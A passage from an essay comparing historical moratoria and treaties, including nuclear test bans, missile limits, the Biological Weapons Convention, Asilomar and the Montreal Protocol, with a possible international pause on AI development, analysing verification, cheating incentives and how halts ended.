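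Kennedy said that the tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority, but that another series might if the West stood still. He had reason to stress the danger, because he was justifying his own decision to test. But Khrushchev had said in 1960 that a country that broke the moratorium would force others "to take the same road". He knew what the response would be and resumed testing anyway, under pressure from his military, so a credible threat to resume was not enough to keep this halt in place.

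Kennedy promised never again to offer a moratorium on nuclear testing without inspections. He concluded that American laboratories could not stay ready to restart at short notice, because top scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place. An AI company would face the same difficulty in a long pause. If its best researchers leave while a rival's secretly keep working, its threat to restart weakens every month.

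### Why the treaty of 1963 left out underground tests

The Geneva negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, which would have covered a fifth of the around 100 unidentified tremors implied on Soviet territory. Kennedy's officials later thought eight to ten would deter cheating. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev never offered more than three.

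Suppose ten of those 100 tremors were secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which sites to visit and always recognised a test site.

| Visits a year | Chance of exposing at least one of ten secret tests | Chance of exposing a single secret test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 90% | 20% |
| 8 | 58% | 8% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |

The difference between eight visits and three was therefore worth arguing about if a cheat needed a series of tests, but neither number offered much protection if one test was enough.

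Khrushchev had another reason to refuse. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which inspection reveals too much to be acceptable.

In December 1959, according to the *Memorandum From McCone to the AEC General Manager*, American officials decided to study a treaty that would ban only those underground tests large enough for instruments to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to such a deal in the spring of 1960, before the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, they settled for a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere,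 under water and in space, where each could monitor the other from outside its borders, but allowed them underground.

The treaty is still in force. It ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. But France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground for years. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. American generals accepted it on the condition that underground testing would continue, which became routine.

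Monitoring has improved, but it still cannot identify very small nuclear tests. Most countries have since signed a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force. Its monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, a tenth of the size discussed in Geneva. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) explains that the network recorded two small tremors on the day of the alleged test, but both were far too weak for it to determine their cause. If the treaty had been in force, inspectors could have visited the site. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", so tremors that nobody can explain could help end a halt that has lasted for decades.

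### The 1972 limits on missiles and missile defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting their weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a later amendment reduced the limit to one site. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

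Both governments had come to see missile defence as dangerous. Suppose that each side has 2,000 single-warhead missiles, and that a surprise attack would destroy 1,700 of the victim's. A defence that can stop 300 warheads is of little use against an attack by all 2,000, but it would stop everything the victim had left. Missile defence would therefore create an especially expensive form of the security dilemma, giving each side more reason to strike first in a crisis and to build more missiles to be sure of getting through the other's defence.

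Satellites were enough to check these limits because anything that broke them would be large and take years to build. Both sides could count missile silos, watch submarines under construction and spot the huge radars that a national defence would need. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide these things from them. Neither side could have built a useful national defence before the other noticed and added more missiles.

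One violation showed how much time there was to respond. In 1983 American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar, which had never operated. The United States argued about the breach for six years and suffered no military harm from it.

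However, satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the interim agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, so warhead numbers rose steeply while launcher numbers stayed within the agreed limits. As in 1963, the two sides had limited only what they could observe, and they continued to compete in the rest.

The missile-defence treaty ended through a permitted withdrawal, not cheating. It allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, which President George W. Bush gave in December 2001. He wanted to defend the United States against missiles from smaller hostile states, and with the Soviet Union gone he worried less about how Moscow would react. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to reduce long-range weapons. In 2018 President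 Putin presented new weapons designed to evade American defences.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years because neither side wanted to leave, and it failed once the United States did. Monitoring can reveal a violation, but it does not stop a government from openly withdrawing when its incentives change. The notice period gave Russia time to adjust, which the United States did not have when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

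Limits on long-range weapons lasted longer, under a series of later agreements. The last of these, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *After New START* (2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving both countries without legally binding limits. It had already lost much of its force because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

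In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, apparently did not reply before the deadline. A week after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The Soviet promise of 1959 also applied only as long as the other side held back. Each country can still count the other's silos and bombers by satellite, but either could load more warheads onto its existing missiles.

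A third country makes a new agreement harder. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning, Trump said he had asked China to stop building up its arsenal, and that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return, which he called "a hard thing". Talks between the United States and China over AI could easily stall at the same point.

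### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's programme to develop biological weapons, which officials had come to regard as having little military use. Britain proposed an international ban, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. As Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the American and Soviet negotiators removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection. Countries signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

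At the end of 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. Soviet scientists also tried to use genetic engineering to make diseases deadlier or resistant to antibiotics.

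Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, tries to explain the decision. Soviet biologists wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering and could get it by stressing its military uses. The general in charge of biological weapons wanted to save his programme from colleagues who thought it was useless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas thinks the general probably told them the Americans were lying and had merely moved their work into private companies and universities.

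American intelligence had made that story easier to believe. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that America still had a secret programme, apparently without informing the rest of the government. Leitenberg called this "incomprehensibly foolish", but concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that it had not affected the Soviet decision. The evidence about motives is thin. The key military documents remain secret, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the programme together, so their accounts are not independent.

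The Soviet Union could hide a programme in laboratories that looked civilian, and for the same reason the United States could not prove that it had stopped its own. The American halt was sincere and public, but it still failed to reassure the people in Moscow who mattered. A company that announced an end to its AI research would have the same trouble convincing its rivals.

An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Clear evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. By then, the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years. Very few people in the Soviet government had known about the programme, because officials had classified it even more strictly than nuclear weapons.

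Discovery did not lead to a prompt remedy either. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied what he knew to be true. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but kept on the officers who ran it. Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visits, then let the talks on arranging them collapse. The three main military sites were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg was writing in 2014.

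Halting was the Americans' best choice whatever the Soviet Union did, because they did not think biological weapons were worth having. That made their halt sincere, but it also meant they could not credibly threaten to resume their program, so a country that cheated could expect nothing worse than complaints.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit. The convention may well deserve some, though governments that shared the American view of these weapons would have had little reason to build them anyway.

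Countries have tried for half a century to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, without success. Talks on a binding inspection protocol broke down in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 has until 11 December 2026 to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference. By August its members had agreed on about 90 per cent of the text, but every decision requires consensus, and the United States was still questioning references to "legally-binding" measures in the passages on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* described progress on some points and deep disagreement on others, such as controls on the transfer of biological materials.

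### The recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974–75

Scientists sometimes stop without waiting for governments. In the early 1970s biologists learned how to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous germ. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT, and the group asked researchers everywhere to suspend the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumour viruses or might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

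*Science* published their letter in July. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says that scientists "universally observed" it despite many protests. The moratorium had no inspectors or formal penalties.

Cheating would have brought little benefit. A biologist who broke the moratorium could gain from making a discovery first only by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach. The field was also small, and its members depended on one another's good opinion and on public grants. They gave up little by waiting, since most other experiments could continue and everyone expected the wait to be short.

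In February 1975, after a halt of about seven months, about 150 scientists, together with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume experiments. They proposed matching the precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened organisms that could hardly survive outside them, and scientists would continue to put off the most dangerous work. The conference led to guidelines from the National Institutes of Health in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, and the agency relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

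The moratorium ended because it had served its purpose. Its organisers had tied it to a specific question, called a meeting to answer that question, and accepted rules for restarting. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 had set end dates or internal reasons for ending, but the field as a whole had not agreed on comparable conditions.

The claim that everyone complied is uncertain. The Soviet Union was then building a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Nobody knows whether its scientists did any of the suspended experiments in those seven months, and their colleagues abroad had no way of finding out. Peer pressure works on scientists who want to publish, so it may not have restrained those working in secret.

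### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these halts concerned chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Emissions do the same damage wherever they occur, as the OECD notes, so no country could protect itself alone. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve production and use, and they later agreed to a complete phase-out.

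The countries that negotiated in Montreal agreed to act before they were sure of the danger. Elizabeth DeSombre, who studies environmental treaties, notes that negotiations began while both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. In Barrett's threshold model, uncertainty makes players reluctant to bear their share of the cost. The Montreal negotiators changed what each country could gain by staying out, though the uncertainty remained.

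Chemical companies could develop replacements for most uses of CFCs, and a ban would create a market for them. The big producers could therefore expect to sell the replacements, and some came to prefer a rule that applied to every country to the risk that only their own would restrict them. Without substitutes, governments would have had to ask people to give up refrigeration.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading in CFCs, and later in some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. According to Duncan Brack, the ban was meant to persuade more countries to join and to prevent factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Countries that had not joined were exempt if they could show that they were following the treaty's rules.

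Suppose that a country has 100 equal trading partners, that trade with each is worth 1, and that such measures stop members from trading with outsiders. Joining costs the country 20, after subtracting what it gains from a healthier ozone layer. If k of its partners are members, joining is worth k − 20 and staying out is worth 100 − k, so joining is better when k is more than 60.

The trade measures have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Without them, each country would save 20 by staying out, whatever the others did. Now every country wants to join if most others have, but none wants to be among the first.

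*Participation thresholds.* Like the conditional pledges described earlier, a treaty can avoid the problem of going first by taking effect only once enough countries have joined (more than 60 in the example). The actual protocol required at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Negotiators included the share of consumption because a treaty among 11 small users would have imposed costs without protecting the ozone layer. Meeting the threshold required several of the largest consumers, but no single country could block the treaty by staying out. Governments met it in time for the protocol to take effect at the start of 1989.

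Threats to restrict trade also become more believable as membership grows. Cutting off non-members is expensive while most countries are outside, but once only a few are left, it costs members almost nothing and protects their own industries from cheaper competitors.

The payments were for poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem and would have found it expensive to switch. In the example, a country for which joining costs 120 would stay out even if everyone else had joined, because it could gain at most 100 from trade. A payment of slightly more than 20 would make joining worthwhile.

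The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Gallagher recounts that representatives of 60 countries met in London in June 1990 to revise it and created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India, which had refused to sign in 1987, then joined. The delay and the payments allowed the protocol to keep its trade measures without penalizing countries simply for being poor.

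Trade measures and payments can support each other. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for the negotiations over plastic pollution, describes two problems that any such treaty has to solve: giving countries a reason to join and stopping outsiders from benefiting for free. A payment helps with the first but may encourage countries to hold out for more. Restricting trade with countries that stay out discourages this.

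Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987). Members have changed its rules repeatedly, and the consolidated text lists revisions agreed as recently as 2018. Because they could revise the rules, they could start with modest cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals and tighten them as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

Some producers did cheat. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. The breach took about six years to discover, which would be far too long in Gan's model of an AI halt. The delay was tolerable here because the ozone layer takes decades to recover and an illegal factory gained some money but no power over other countries.

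### What the lasting halts had in common

With the treaty of 1963 counted separately from the moratorium before it, the cases compare as follows:

| What stopped | Danger | What a cheat could gain | How others could find out | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Fallout and public anger | A head start in weapon design | Easily above ground, poorly underground; preparations were hidden | Soviet restart after 34 months |
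| Tests outside the ground, from 1963 | The same | Little, since both sides could test underground | Monitoring from afar | Still in force |
| Missile defences and new missile launchers, from 1972 | A costly arms race and fear of a first strike | A military advantage, but only after years of building | Satellites | America left the defence treaty in 2002; the last missile limits expired in 2026 |
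| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Disease used as a weapon | Weapons that rivals had given up | Mainly defectors | Large secret violation; ban still in force |
| Some DNA experiments, 1974–75 | Accidental release of a new germ | A discovery, if published | Publication and colleagues | Planned restart after about seven months |
| CFCs, from 1989 | Loss of the ozone layer | Cheap production and illegal sales | Trade records and air samples | Still in force |

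For decades, the 1963 test ban treaty, the 1972 arms limits and the Montreal Protocol each kept rivals from doing something important. Under all three, outsiders could discover a serious breach without the violator's permission and had time to respond before it did them much harm. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons ban from the day it took effect, which shows that a written agreement alone was not enough.

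The lasting halts also left the rivals other ways to advance. The superpowers could still test underground and add warheads to their missiles, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. That is probably a large part of why they agreed.

These halts are difficult to copy because the alternative left open to rivals can carry the original danger. Underground tests produced no worldwide fallout, and substitutes did far less damage to the ozone layer, but extra warheads did not avoid the original danger. If a treaty limited the size of AI training runs, companies might reach the same threshold by developing better algorithms. It would be safer to let companies go on developing products from existing models, provided that this work did not itself make the models much more dangerous.

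### How well the comparisons fit AI

The test moratorium is a good guide to the risk that countries will use a halt to prepare to resume. A large training run, like a nuclear test, takes months to prepare, and a country could do that work during a halt without obviously breaking it. The comparison is weaker on detection, because instruments around the world recorded the Soviet tests of 1961, but none can detect a training run from another continent.

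Satellites can spot very large data centres much as they spot missile silos, but data centres, unlike silos, have many uses. The parties to the 1972 agreements also had years to deal with a violation, while the rivals in Gan's example have months.

The biological weapons ban and an AI halt share the problems that should worry negotiators most: the same laboratories and skills serve civilian and military purposes, small teams can make progress out of sight, and inspectors would have to enter sensitive places. With AI, however, inspectors can count chips, which helps at least until better algorithms make small hidden clusters dangerous.

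Like the AI researchers who signed this year's open letter, Berg and his colleagues were the first to call for caution about their own work. But biologists in 1974 had little money at stake and published what they found, whereas AI companies have investors to satisfy and keep many of their methods secret. Asilomar is more useful as a model for ending a pause than for enforcing one.

The Montreal Protocol shows how to make joining an agreement attractive, and parts of its approach could work for AI. A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, much as a few firms dominated CFCs, so members of an AI agreement could refuse to supply outsiders. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten, but it could offer to ease those restrictions. The extra chips could also help China catch up faster if it secretly restarted development. Superintelligence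 also differs from CFCs in that it might bring military dominance, and a government that wants to build it first has no obvious substitute.

This evidence comes from very few cases, all of them famous. Historians write about halts that succeeded or failed dramatically, and seldom about proposals that died before anyone stopped. Several of the cases also involve the same two superpowers, so they are not independent tests. Three of the six halts lasted, and a feature assigned at random to three of the six would match those three one time in 20. Someone who looked at ten unrelated features of this kind would have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The case for visible limits is stronger than a match found this way because the theory predicts that they matter. But the theory also predicts that the size of the prize matters, and no halt on the list involved a prize as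 large as the one some governments expect from AI.
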